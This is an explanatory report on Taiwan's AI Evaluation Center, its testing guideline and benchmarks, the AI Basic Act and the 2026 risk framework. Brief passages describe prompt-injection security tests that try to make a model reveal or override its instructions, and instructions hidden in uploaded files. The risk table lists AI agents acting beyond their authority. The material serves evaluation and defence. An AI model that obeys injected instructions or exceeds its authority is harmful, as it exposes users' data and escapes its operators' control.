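# Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center (AIEC) under the AI Basic Act and national AI rules

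## What AIEC is and how it tests AI systems

The AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC) is the Taiwanese government's centre for testing AI systems. Most of its work so far concerns large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) launched the centre in December 2023, two years before parliament passed a general law on AI. The centre now also publishes a ranking of Taiwanese and foreign models by how well they understand Taiwan's language, society and values.

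Several other public bodies affect what AIEC can do. The Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, is headed by the premier and approves the national plans that ministries carry out. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) promotes research, including a Taiwanese language model named TAIDE, and is the central authority under the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 14 January 2026. The Act requires moda to provide or recommend assessment tools but does not name AIEC. In an April 2026 report to parliament, moda said it is responsible for telecommunications, information, cybersecurity, the internet and broadcasting (數位發展部, 2026). Sector regulators oversee other fields. For example, the Financial Supervisory Commission is responsible for banks.

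AIEC originated in the Taiwan AI Action Plan 2.0, which the Executive Yuan approved in February 2023 for 2023 to 2026. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部, moda) lists the plan's five tasks as talent, technology and industry, the operating environment for AI, international influence, and the social questions that AI raises. The centre falls under the operating environment. For that task, the plan, as later quoted by moda's Administration for Digital Industries (ADI), calls for setting up an evaluation centre and promoting AI norms and standards that connect with international ones.

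The centre launched on 6 December 2023 at the National Taipei University of Technology. Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023) records that the digital minister, Audrey Tang, and the head of the NSTC attended, along with model developers including Meta, Microsoft and the TAIDE team. Two months earlier, a Taiwanese research institution had withdrawn a language model after it apparently produced controversial content. The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates other agencies, opened an inquiry, and 監察院's *調查報告* treats the episode as a sign that Taiwan lacked training text in traditional Chinese, the script used on the island. The action plan was already eight months old by then, so the withdrawal cannot have been the reason for the centre, though it may help to explain why so much of the later testing concerns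 local content.

### Who tests and who verifies

The fullest official account of the centre's design is 數位發展部數位產業署's *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (March 2024), ADI's draft reference guideline on evaluating AI products and systems. It defines AIEC as a steering committee, which sets and promotes the evaluation system at the policy level, and a technical review group, which checks that the test items are sound and complete. Laboratories, rather than either group, run the tests when a developer applies.

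At a 2024 meeting with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Tang described this as a "two tiered system". According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, the upper tier decides what to test and guides the development of the tools, while laboratories in the lower tier apply those tools and write reports. The ministry would run the first laboratory as a pilot, and private ones would follow from 2025. Timmy Lin, speaking for the centre, said it planned to help companies set up laboratories and to extend its tests to object detection, audio and image models.

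The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a large applied-research organisation, and the National Institute of Cyber Security (NICS) do the practical work. The guideline's title page lists them as the bodies that carried out the project, and Tang named the same pair at the 2024 meeting. Their division of labour is less well documented. *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南* (2026), an unofficial guide on a general-interest website, places the testing laboratory at ITRI's measurement centre and the verification body at NICS. ITRI produces the raw results, and NICS reviews them against the criteria and issues the certificate.

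Testing and verification are split for a reason familiar in product safety. A laboratory that both ran the tests and decided whether the product passed would be judging its own work, and it would have a commercial motive to please the developers who hire it. Under the split, a second body checks the test report and gains nothing if it is careless or generous. However, the guideline defines verification loosely enough that this body can assess documents from either an approved laboratory or the developer itself, so "verified" alone does not establish that an independent laboratory ran the tests.

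The same unofficial guide describes four steps for a developer. The developer applies with product documents and an initial risk classification, then connects the model to the test system, either online or as an offline copy where confidentiality matters. The model then takes a free mock test of about 1,725 public questions, followed by the formal test on a confidential set. This process is plausible, and Tang told the companies in 2024 that AIEC would share a sample of its questions and withhold the rest. But the guide is unreliable on details. It gives a 2024 date for a comparison that includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and it describes full evaluation as mandatory for high-risk systems, which contradicts ADI's own text.

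The guideline defines accreditation as an accreditation body's formal confirmation that an organisation is competent to do a particular job. The guide calls ITRI's laboratory "accredited", but it also reports that, as of March 2026, AIEC hoped to obtain accreditation from the Taiwan Accreditation Foundation within two years. This most likely means that AIEC had approved the laboratory itself and that outside accreditation for AI testing was still to come. Until that accreditation is granted, foreign regulators and buyers have little formal reason to accept an AIEC report as equal to one from an accredited laboratory in their own country.

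### The 2024 evaluation guideline

ADI wrote the guideline for developers and users of AI in the five industries under moda: information, telecommunications, broadcasting, cybersecurity and the internet. In the conclusion, ADI also invites government agencies at every level to use it. The guideline does not cover hospitals, banks or carmakers because other authorities supervise them. ADI describes the guideline as voluntary.

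It sorts AI systems into four risk levels, which ADI took from the European Union's AI Act while it was still a draft. The highest level, unacceptable risk, covers social scoring, mass biometric policing, and manipulation that causes physical or psychological harm. High risk covers uses such as critical infrastructure, school admissions, recruitment, credit scoring, border control and sentencing. Chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfake generators carry limited risk, and spam filters and video games carry low risk.

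Each risk level has modest consequences. For a high-risk system, ADI suggests an evaluation suited to the field of use. For a limited-risk system, the company decides whether to have an evaluation, though it should warn people about possible harm before they use the product. Low-risk systems are left to the company's discretion. The guideline is voluntary and cannot prohibit anything, so its statement that systems of unacceptable risk "will be prohibited" is best read as a summary of the European rule.

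These levels don't fit the tests well. The first version of AIEC's automated tool handled only language models, and the guideline recommends testing a language model only where its use is high-risk. An ordinary chatbot is one level lower, where testing is optional. So the products the tool could test most easily were largely ones that makers had no reason to submit under the guideline.

數位發展部數位產業署 names ten items on which to evaluate a system. Only five of them came with a test for language models.

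| Item | Meaning in the guideline | Test for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No harm to people, property or the environment when a function fails | None |
| Explainability | Someone can describe how inputs lead to outputs | None |
| Resilience | The system adapts to new environments and needs | None |
| Fairness | Equal treatment of groups and individuals | Swap a personal attribute and compare answers |
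| Accuracy | Outputs lie close to the true result | Use of Taiwanese vocabulary |
| Transparency | Users have information on purpose, training data and design | None |
| Accountability | A responsible party can trace and explain decisions | None |
| Reliability | Performance holds up under noise and surprises | Keyword summaries, self-consistency, misspelt words |
| Privacy | Personal facts stay protected | Probing for identity, telephone and card numbers |
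| Security | The system withstands attack and misuse | Attempts to extract or override its instructions |

Soon after the launch, Tang had said that the centre tests all ten, and suggested that no counterpart abroad covered a broader range. The March 2024 text shows that the centre still only intended to test much of that range. Tang explained to the AI companies that some items can be tested automatically, while others need expert review or the public's views. For example, a program can check whether a reply contains a credit card number, but it cannot easily check whether a company will take responsibility for a wrong decision.

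### How the language-model tests work

The developer connects its model to AIEC's tool through a programming interface. A tester picks the item, the risk level and the field of use, and the tool sends the questions, checks the replies and reports the share that are correct. Developers must also give AIEC the model's settings, such as its "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are. Otherwise AIEC might test a different configuration from the one customers use.

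Some of the tests are much narrower than the names of their items suggest. The guideline defines accuracy as closeness to the truth, but the test checks whether a model uses Taiwanese words. In Tang's example, a model asked to translate "potato" should answer 馬鈴薯, the usual word in Taiwan, and not 土豆, the usual word in mainland China. Tang conceded to Meta's representative that this criterion was "somewhat domestic" and had no counterpart in the American risk management framework from which AIEC drew many of its other items.

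In one reliability test, the model writes a short article around a given word and is then asked to identify the article's keyword, which should be the same word. This checks whether the model is consistent with itself. In another, testers misspell a word or scramble its characters and see whether the model still translates the sentence properly. To test security, they enter text designed to make the model reveal its hidden instructions or break its rules, an attack known as prompt injection.

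To test fairness, testers start with a list of attributes that could prompt bias. The guideline lists sixteen, including race, age, gender identity, religion, politics, occupation, marriage and pregnancy. Testers write questions that mention one of these attributes, change that detail, and check whether the model's answers agree, either automatically or with a person's help. The guideline includes no sample questions, so the following example is invented. A tester asks whether a bank should lend NT$500,000 to a married man of 40 who earns NT$60,000 a month, then asks the same question about a divorced man of the same age and income. If the model approves the first loan but requires a guarantor for the second, it fails on that pair because only marital status differed.

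The method takes few resources and needs no agreed "right" answer about the loan. But because it only compares the two answers, a model that turned down both men for a foolish reason would pass, as would one that refused to discuss loans at all. Language models also vary their wording, and sometimes their conclusions, when asked the same question twice, so a tester would have to ask each version many times to separate prejudice from chance. Some differences are also appropriate. For example, advice about medicines should change when the patient is pregnant. The guideline doesn't specify how many pairs to use, how similar two answers must be, or what share of mismatches is too many, so two laboratories could both follow it and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

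It is unclear whether ADI ever finalised the guideline. The 2024 text has "draft" in its title and allows moda, ADI or AIEC to amend it by announcement. By 2026 the ministry was describing AIEC's work quite differently, with three criteria instead of ten. The guideline is therefore good evidence of how moda designed the scheme, but weaker evidence of how laboratories test models today.

### The published results

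TAIDE was the first model AIEC is known to have tested. Tang told companies that TAIDE's evaluation had begun as a pilot, invited them to join on the same terms, and promised continuous reports on whether each new version had improved. Certificates came later, and mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification* reports that a model from the Taiwanese company APMIC was one of the first traditional Chinese models to pass. Passing implies some kind of threshold, but the guideline contains none.

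The results that attract attention now come from a separate benchmark for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run under its own laws and that reflects its own outlook. AIEC began the benchmark in March 2025 and ranks models on their comprehension of traditional Chinese, understanding of Taiwanese society, and agreement with Taiwan's values. By 29 July 2026 the centre had assessed 163 models, according to *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社) on a speech by Lin Yi-ching, the current digital minister. Five weeks later it had assessed 188.

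moda explained the design when it released that larger set of results on 2 September 2026. 邱 (2026), in *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系*, carries the ministry's announcement. For language, AIEC used questions from the Chinese paper of Taiwan's university entrance examination, and for society it used the social studies paper, in both cases from the past five years. The values questions rest on positions that command a degree of consensus in Taiwan.

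Lin said the questions cover matters on which Taiwan's governing and opposition parties agree with each other but not with China, according to 吳's (2026) report for the public broadcaster PTS, *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4*. His example was the relation between the media and the government. The expected answer in Taiwan is that the press watches over those in power, while in China it is that the press speaks for them.

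This rule keeps the test out of party politics, which is a merit in a test run by a government ministry, but it also limits what the test can detect. The questions distinguish a Taiwanese outlook from Beijing's, and a model with generally liberal and democratic leanings could answer many of them correctly even with little information about Taiwan. The test leaves out questions that divide the Taiwanese themselves, so an agency or a school can't use a high score to judge whether a model handles those questions fairly.

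The top three models in September were American: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Taiwanese model, Yating (雅婷智慧), came fourth. Lin said Yating has 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while each of the three models above it has more than a trillion. Models from APMIC and from the research institute of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn finished in the top 20. Google's model dates from 2025 and was no longer the company's best, so a model evidently does not have to be the newest or most capable to rank high.

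Companies have been quick to advertise their rankings. APMIC announced that its ACE-1 model ranked in the top five overall and first on Taiwan values in the 6 May 2026 results, according to Wang's *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* in the trade paper DIGITIMES. In late November, Foxconn's institute claimed that its new FoxBrain v2.1 ranked second in the world "on the evaluation data compiled so far". Its statement, which appears in 三立新聞網's *鴻海研究院FoxBrain 台灣主權AI評測居全球第2*, is more useful than APMIC's because it includes scores: 96.20% correct on Chinese learning, 91.37% on civic knowledge and 98.00% on Taiwan's core values.

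Those figures show that each criterion is scored as a simple percentage of correct answers, but not how AIEC combines the three scores into one rank. A plain average would give FoxBrain 95.19%, but neither moda's September announcement nor Foxconn's statement mentions weights or a pass mark. The benchmark ranks models rather than passing or failing them.

With scores this high, a handful of questions could decide several places at the top of the ranking. On a set of 500 questions, a model with ten wrong answers would score 98%, and a rival with twelve would score 97.6%. Past examination papers are also public, and developers may have trained their models on them, either deliberately or by collecting web text in bulk. A model that had memorised the answers would appear to understand Taiwan. AIEC's practice of holding questions back guards against this in principle, but not for examination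 questions that are already public. Foxconn's institute itself cautioned that the results reflect one set of questions and test conditions, not a model's general ability in language, reasoning or industrial use.

### What the three criteria leave out

Lin said in July that the evaluations should help users understand the capabilities and risks of different models, Taiwan News reported. The benchmark helps much more with capabilities than with risks. Of the ten items in the 2024 guideline, it mainly tests accuracy. It goes well beyond the old vocabulary test in this respect, because a model must work out the right answer to each examination question. Knowledge of local society may also help a model avoid some errors that come from applying another country's laws or customs.

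The ranking does not cover the other four items for which ADI had designed tests. A model could rank first and still repeat a customer's identity number to a stranger, obey a malicious instruction hidden in a document, or give a divorced applicant worse terms than a married one. The three criteria also do not cover safety, explainability, resilience, transparency or accountability, for which the guideline offered no language-model test. A buyer who needs to know about any of these has to ask the developer for an AIEC report on that item and check which version of the model the report covers.

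The ministry plans to move on to specialised models for law, finance, education and medicine. Lin Chun-hsiu, ADI's director-general, said in September that other ministries would supply the rules and professional knowledge of their fields as a basis for the tests. Officials from the justice and education ministries and the Financial Supervisory Commission attended the announcement. Questions from a financial regulator would make the benchmark far more relevant to a bank, but they would still measure only what a model knows about finance. The bank would need separate tests to check whether the model leaks account details.

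## How the AI Basic Act gave the digital ministry its evaluation duties

AIEC opened under a cabinet action plan rather than a statute. Two years later, parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which gave moda a legal duty to do work similar to what AIEC was already doing.

In Taiwan, a basic law (基本法) sets government policy for a whole field and leaves most of the binding rules to other statutes. In *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, the legal scholar Chang Chung-hsin (2026) classes the AI Basic Act as soft law because it addresses government bodies, not companies or individuals, and contains no penalties. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) also finds that the Act places no obligations on the private sector. The Act can therefore affect developers only through a ministry's own rules.

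### From draft to law

Legislators had proposed AI bills since May 2019, but the cabinet began planning its own only in 2024. According to TIPLO's *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024), the NSTC published a draft of 18 articles on 15 July that year. It took comments until 13 September and sent the draft to the Executive Yuan in October.

On 26 February 2025 the Executive Yuan assigned the bill to moda, along with the job of interpreting the law once it took effect. According to Chang, the cabinet reasoned that AI affected national security and that high-risk uses affected people's rights. Moda was already responsible for AI risk management and data governance.

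Parliament went ahead without a cabinet bill. Its hearings began in April 2025, and in June legislators from the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) asked moda to submit the cabinet's version by 15 July. The ministry missed that date. Taipei Times (2025) reported that two committees reviewed the legislators' own bills on 4 August and agreed on only the title and three provisions, which covered promoting AI technology, incentives for industry and sharing data for training. The committees left evaluation and risk to negotiations between the parties.

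The cabinet approved its bill on 28 August 2025. Parliament passed the Act on 23 December, and it took effect when the president promulgated it on 14 January 2026. The table compares the provisions that matter most for AIEC.

| Subject | NSTC draft, July 2024 | Cabinet bill, August 2025 | Act, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment tools | Moda and other agencies "may" provide or recommend them (Art. 9) | "May" or "should": English summaries disagree (Art. 8) | Moda and other agencies "shall" provide or recommend them (Art. 5) |
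| Risk framework | Moda should develop it (Art. 10) | Moda should develop it (Art. 9) | Moda shall promote it and help regulators write rules (Art. 16) |
| Sector rules on risk | Regulators "may" write them (Art. 10) | Regulators "should", as needed (Art. 9) | Regulators "shall", as needed (Art. 16) |
| Verification and similar mechanisms | Government should use them (Art. 12) | Government "may" establish them (Art. 10) | No equivalent article |
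| Central competent authority | None | None | NSTC (Art. 2) |
| Whom regulators consult about gaps in the law | NSTC (Art. 17) | Moda (Art. 16) | NSTC (Art. 18) |

### How an option became a duty

Under the 2024 draft, moda and other agencies "may provide or recommend" tools or methods for assessment and verification. This wording comes from an English version of the draft that ASIFMA (2024), a trade association for banks and asset managers in Asia, reproduced with its comments. The enacted Chinese text has 應 ("shall") in place of "may".

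The first draft and the final Act certainly differ, but it is unclear whether the cabinet or parliament made the change. The law firm TIPLO's *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025) uses "should" in its summary of the cabinet's clause, while PPC Land's *Taiwan drafts AI Basic Act amid chip dominance and regulatory gaps* uses "may". TIPLO's version is slightly preferable because PPC Land also describes moda as the bill's competent authority, although the bill named none.

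Moda can meet this duty by either providing tools or simply recommending them. In its notes on the 2024 draft, the NSTC envisaged both domestic and foreign tools. Moda could therefore comply by pointing a regulator to a test from an American standards body or a private laboratory, without using AIEC. The Act also places the duty on "other relevant agencies."

The purpose of the tools also became narrower. In the 2024 draft, they were meant to help regulators with "the matters mentioned in the preceding paragraph", which covered every harm the government should prevent, from physical injury to false advertising. The Act keeps this cross-reference, but the preceding paragraph is now a new one on high-risk applications. On a literal reading, moda's duty covers only tools that help regulators with high-risk findings and the warnings that follow. TIPLO's summary of the cabinet bill does not mention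 the new paragraph, so parliament probably added it, perhaps without noticing its effect on the cross-reference. The ministry can still offer tools for other purposes, but Article 5 does not clearly require it to.

Parliament also left out of the Act an article that would have suited AIEC better. The NSTC had wanted the government to make AI more trustworthy through mechanisms that included standards, verification and testing. The cabinet bill kept a weaker version, under which the government "may" establish such mechanisms through laws or guidelines. Without that article, regulators can still require tests in the rules for their own sectors, but the Act doesn't present testing as a general means of governing AI.

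The clause on risk classification is stronger in the Act than in the 2024 draft. The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese legal advocacy group, had complained that the draft said only that regulators "may" follow moda's framework, and asked what practical use such a rule would have. Article 16 now requires regulators to follow the framework and write risk-based rules, but only as far as needed for risk management in their field, so a regulator that sees no such need can still do nothing.

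ASIFMA had asked the government to publish factors and let each business decide whether its own use of AI was high-risk, arguing that a fixed official list would become outdated as the technology changed. The Act instead has the sector regulator decide, in consultation with moda. This matters for AIEC because the regulator needs evidence about products it did not build, whereas a company that classifies itself could choose its own tests.

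### The dispute over who should lead

According to K&L Gates' *Taiwan's Executive Yuan Has Passed the Draft Bill of the Basic Act* (2025), the cabinet planned to create no new agency for AI and to have moda coordinate the existing ones as they drew up detailed rules. The bill did not name a competent authority, the body responsible for a law as a whole. Chang describes this as normal for a basic law.

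Opposition legislators insisted that the act name a competent authority. Chang lists six groups of legislators whose bills gave that role to the NSTC. The two opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party, together outnumber the DPP in parliament and voted the provision through. DPP members objected that basic laws traditionally do not specify a competent authority, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025).

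The Judicial Reform Foundation had argued in 2024 that a basic law should specify who is in charge and by when they must act, and that under the NSTC's draft no authority would be responsible for monitoring progress. The cabinet's delays gave the opposition another argument for naming an authority in the law. At the August 2025 committee meeting, KMT legislator Ko Chih-en said she did not believe the explanation that ministries were still negotiating, and her colleague Huang Chien-hao complained that the bill had been on hold for eight years.

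These are good reasons to name an authority, but they do not explain why it should be the NSTC. The council had written the first draft and promotes AI research. Moda had taken over the bill, was preparing the risk framework and already had an evaluation centre. If the main concern was risk, moda was the more obvious choice. The published accounts of the debate give no clear reason for preferring the NSTC.

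In *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*, Chuang and Kuo report that moda and the NSTC both advised against some provisions in committee. Critics feared overlapping structures and thought choosing an authority early would make policy harder to change. Chuang and Kuo also ask which of the two bodies should manage the rules that follow from the Act.

Article 2 of the AI Basic Act makes the NSTC the central authority but leaves matters within a sector regulator's remit to that regulator. Articles 5 and 16 give moda the work on tools and risk. IAPP's *Taiwan's strategic leap into AI* describes the NSTC as the primary regulator and moda as having many critical operational responsibilities.

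A regulator may have to consult both moda and the NSTC. For example, if the Financial Supervisory Commission wants to know whether an AI system for approving loans is a high-risk application, it must consult moda. If it then finds that existing law has no rule for such systems, it must consult the NSTC on how to interpret the Act in the meantime. Under the cabinet bill, it would have consulted moda about such gaps in the law.

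AmCham Taiwan's *Explaining Taiwan's AI Basic Act* (2024) criticised the first draft for not defining how moda would work with other agencies to reduce risks. The Act improves on this by requiring sector regulators to consult moda before making a high-risk finding, and by requiring moda to help them write their rules. But regulators do not need moda's consent to make a finding, and the Act provides no procedure if moda disagrees.

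### The national committee

Article 6 adds another body, the National AI Strategy Special Committee. The premier convenes it, and its members include scholars, industry and civil society representatives, ministers and heads of local governments. It coordinates and supervises AI policy across the government and draws up national guidelines for AI development. It must meet at least once a year, and the NSTC does its staff work.

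The cabinet had argued that this committee was unnecessary. In a written report for a committee meeting in May 2025, it told legislators that existing meetings between ministries could handle major AI events. Three ministers without portfolio already led a group on digital policy and law, which had a subgroup on AI legislation. Chang expects the new committee to take over some of that group's functions, which would reduce the duplication that critics feared.

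The committee, under Premier Cho Jung-tai, first met on 23 June 2026. *From principles to practice* (Tseng, 2026) reports that it adopted the NSTC's national guideline in principle. Cho presented "sovereign AI" as the governing idea and told ministries to align their resources with the strategy. The infrastructure programme supporting the strategy includes an evaluation framework "rooted in democratic values". This resembles AIEC's benchmark on Taiwanese values, though Tseng does not mention the centre. The committee could fund AIEC or encourage ministries to use its tests, but Article 6 gives it no power to make private developers take them.

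### What follows from a high-risk finding

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that tells patients whether they need to see a doctor. Under Article 5, the health ministry can find, after consulting moda, that the chatbot is a high-risk application. The product must then carry a clear notice or warning. Moda must provide or recommend tools to help the ministry with this work, and the ministry could use them to check how often the chatbot misses an emergency. But the Act does not require the ministry to test the chatbot before making its finding, or the company to submit it for testing.

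Even if the chatbot got a good result, the ministry could still classify it as high-risk because of the harm a rare error might cause. The chatbot could be taken off the market for a bad result only if another law allowed it.

The sentence on warnings does not make clear whether they are required for all high-risk products or only for those that affect minors. It opens with the principle that the government should act in the best interests of children and adolescents, then moves to high-risk products in general. Baker McKenzie lists the requirement twice, once for each group. The broader reading fits the wording better, because the definition of a high-risk product does not mention children. The sentence also does not specify who must attach the warning, so sector rules will probably have to state whether the developer, the seller or the organisation that deploys the system is responsible.

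Article 16 calls for an AI application to be restricted or prohibited "in accordance with laws and regulations" (依法令) if it causes the harms in the first paragraph of Article 5, such as injury, discrimination or a threat to national security. K&L Gates read the cabinet bill as making moda responsible for issuing such bans. But in the Act, the sentence on restriction and prohibition directly follows the duties of sector regulators, so they are the more natural authorities to act.

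The reference to other laws matters because Article 16 alone would probably not allow a regulator to make AIEC testing compulsory. The Judicial Reform Foundation argued in 2024 that a basic law cannot authorize regulations that bind the public, and Chang similarly holds that a basic law's policies take effect only through implementing statutes. On this view, a regulator would need a power in its own legislation to require testing. The health ministry, for instance, might find one in the laws on medical devices.

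### Liability and the two-year deadline

Article 17 requires the government to clarify who is liable when a high-risk application causes harm, and to establish remedies, compensation or insurance. The 2024 draft would have exempted all activity before an application went into use. The Judicial Reform Foundation warned that companies could escape responsibility by saying a product was still being tested. The Act's narrower exemption does not cover testing in real environments or the use of research results in products and services.

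A developer that runs AIEC's questions on an unreleased model in a laboratory would probably stay within the exemption, but a hospital that tries the same model on real patients would not. Article 17 does not make a developer's liability depend on whether it has an AIEC certificate. Until new rules arrive, ordinary law applies. According to PPC Land, the Civil Code generally requires proof of fault, while the Consumer Protection Act imposes strict liability. A court might treat a test report as evidence of care in a dispute about fault, but the AI Basic Act does not require it to do so.

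Article 18 gives the government two years, until January 2028, to bring its rules into line with the Act. The NSTC's draft had no deadline, and the Judicial Reform Foundation had pointed out that Taiwan's basic laws on communications, the oceans and indigenous peoples all set one. Parliament set some shorter deadlines in a separate resolution. One gave moda and other ministries three months to assess AI's effects on human rights, according to moda's report on that assessment. Baker McKenzie's timeline of the Act's deadlines includes no date for assessment tools.

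Sector regulators have begun with guidance rather than binding rules. The Financial Supervisory Commission's AI guidelines date from June 2024, before the Act, and the health ministry issued guidelines on generative AI in medical institutions on 29 May 2026. Tseng argues that the financial guidelines are already a de facto standard of care, because supervisors are likely to consult them in reviews and audits. AIEC's tests could gain practical force in the same way if a regulator recommended them, even if the law didn't require them.

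### AIEC and Article 5

The Act never names AIEC. The closest legal basis for the centre's work is the third paragraph of Article 5, on assessment tools. That provision describes a service to regulators, but AIEC has so far mostly published model rankings for the public and buyers. Ranking models by their knowledge of Taiwanese society does little to help the health ministry decide whether a medical chatbot is dangerous. The centre's tests for privacy leaks or unequal treatment would fit the provision better.

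The Ministry of Digital Affairs does not appear to have publicly cited this paragraph as AIEC's legal basis. Its web page on plans for carrying out the law, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, lists "Providing AI Evaluation and Verification Tools or Methods" as a task but does not mention the centre. Neither does its announcement of the Act's passage, *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. By contrast, the opening lines of the ministry's risk framework cite Article 16 as the framework's basis.

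Chang comes closest to making the connection. Describing the work that the cabinet's digital policy group assigned to ministries, he writes that moda set up AIEC to help sector regulators identify high-risk applications. That is almost exactly the purpose in Article 5, but he cites no article for it. This purpose also cannot fully explain the centre's origins, since AIEC opened seven months before the NSTC published its draft. More likely, the government found a new use for an existing centre.

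Because the Act neither establishes nor protects AIEC, moda could merge or close the centre and still meet its duty by recommending other tools. If moda does rely on Article 5, the article's fourth paragraph would also require it to consult interest groups, industry, scholars, civil society and legal experts on how verification tools are developed. That would include matters such as which questions AIEC asks and what counts as a pass.

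## The 2026 risk framework and where test results could enter it

Article 16 of the AI Basic Act tasked moda (數位發展部) with producing a risk framework for the whole government. The ministry released version 1.0, the AI Risk Classification Framework (人工智慧風險分類框架), on 7 July 2026. It is a procedure for sector regulators to follow when they write rules on AI in their own fields. It does not mention AIEC, but some of the judgements regulators make under it call for the kind of evidence AIEC produces.

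The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, a web page that predates the framework's release, describes the framework as a common language for ministries. Regulators keep final authority and turn its principles into binding rules, so companies have no duties under the framework alone. *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* (Tseng and Cheng, 2026) notes that the framework does not currently bind private uses of AI directly. A bank, for example, would be affected only through a rule or guideline from the Financial Supervisory Commission.

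The framework covers civilian uses of AI and excludes military ones, which fall under defence law. It has no rule for products that serve both purposes. If a company sold the same navigation software to farmers and to the army, the framework would probably apply only to the farmers' use.

### The four steps

The regulator first lists current and expected uses of AI in its field. For each use, it records the purpose, the technology and the people who develop, deploy, use or are affected by it. Every use needs a separate assessment, so the same language model could be high-risk in a hospital but not in a bookshop. AIEC's ranking, by contrast, gives a model one position regardless of how customers use it.

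The regulator then checks each use against a table of 20 types of risk and marks each type "yes", "no" or "not applicable". "Not applicable" means the use contains no source of that risk. "No" means the risk has some connection with the use but falls below the threshold for concern, which Moda does not specify.

In the third step, the regulator assesses whether the risk behind each earlier "yes" could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. A single "yes" at this step makes the use a high-risk application. If the regulator answers "hard to judge", it should monitor the use, collect data and opinions, and assess it again at the next review.

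In the last step, the response, the regulator rates how well existing laws and other measures address each risk (sufficient, partial, insufficient or absent) and plans new measures where they fall short. The new measures range from advice and industry codes to prior approval and bans. The regulator should also consider what people would lose if an industry did not adopt the AI.

### Kinds of risk instead of levels

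The 20 types fall into three groups. The examples of serious harm come from an appendix to the framework.

| Group | Types of risk | Example of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| A. Technical flaws in the system (8) | Security flaws and attacks; lack of transparency or explainability; departure from human intentions and values; dangerous capabilities; privacy and data protection; intellectual property; unfair discrimination; false or misleading information | Someone illegally alters a core financial database and causes losses |
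| B. Operation and human use (6) | Over-reliance and unsafe use; loss of human autonomy; illegal content; fraud and deepfakes; use in cyberattacks; AI agents acting beyond their authority | Automated medical decisions delay emergency treatment |
| C. Effects on society and the environment (6) | Unbalanced competition between companies or countries; concentrated power and unfair sharing of benefits; inequality and worse jobs; damage to the value of human creative work; environmental harm; cognitive warfare and information sovereignty | Mass unemployment exhausts people's savings |

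An AI agent is a system that plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. Cognitive warfare means organised efforts to manipulate what a population believes, such as by using fake accounts and deepfakes before an election. Moda will review the table regularly, and it tells regulators to watch for risks not yet listed.

ADI's 2024 guideline sorted systems into four risk levels and put chatbots at limited risk whether they recommended restaurants or discussed medicines. Under the new framework, a regulator looks at what the chatbot does and what could go wrong.

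The only available account of an official reason for this change is second-hand. Fngi (2026), in *Day 4｜MODA 風險分類框架 × GCP 原生控制對照*, a blog post on cloud security, reports that the deputy digital minister, 侯宜秀, publicly stressed that Taiwan had chosen "classification" (分類) over "grading" (分級), in contrast to the EU. The post doesn't give the date or occasion of the statement. But the approach fits the AI Basic Act, which leaves sector regulators to decide what is high-risk. A list of products at fixed risk levels would have settled many of those decisions in advance.

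The drawback is that a company can't look up its product to learn its legal position, and two regulators could reach different conclusions about similar software. The framework also still grades each use as high-risk or not, and only high-risk uses bring duties under Articles 5 and 17.

That line could be quite low, because regulators need only find that serious harm is possible. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) sets no minimum probability or number of victims. Its examples include large-scale AI training that uses enough electricity to affect Taiwan's carbon target. Applied literally, that example could cover almost any use of a large language model. But moda warns that the examples are illustrative and do not replace judgement of each case, so regulators will probably concentrate on more direct harms.

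### Screening applications for welfare payments

Suppose a county government uses AI to screen applications for emergency relief. A language model reads each applicant's bank statements and household records, and the system labels the case "likely eligible", "likely ineligible" or "unclear". A caseworker makes the final decision. The Ministry of Health and Welfare, which oversees social assistance, carries out the assessment. (Article 19 also requires government bodies to assess the risks of their own AI.)

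The ministry first describes the system, including where the data come from and where the model runs. It lists the software company, the county, the caseworkers and the applicants. It should also list relatives whose income counts towards the household total, because an error about their income could decide the case.

At the second step, the ministry would probably mark "yes" for at least six types. An applicant could hide instructions to the model in an uploaded file, which is a security risk. The system also handles sensitive records, which creates a privacy risk. The model could misread a bank balance, or make more mistakes with Indigenous applicants' names, which do not always follow the usual Chinese pattern. Caseworkers might be unable to explain a refusal, and busy ones might accept every suggestion without checking it. Illegal content is "not applicable" because the system can only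 produce three labels.

The third step is fairly easy in this case. A family wrongly refused relief could be unable to pay for food or rent, and moda's examples of serious harm to basic rights include a review of relief payments that lacks fair procedure. Regulators must also take account of the vulnerability of disadvantaged groups, and most applicants here belong to such groups. After consulting moda, the ministry would therefore very likely find that the system is a high-risk application. moda's Administration for Digital Industries (數位發展部數位產業署) had already put benefit systems on its list of high-risk products in 2024.

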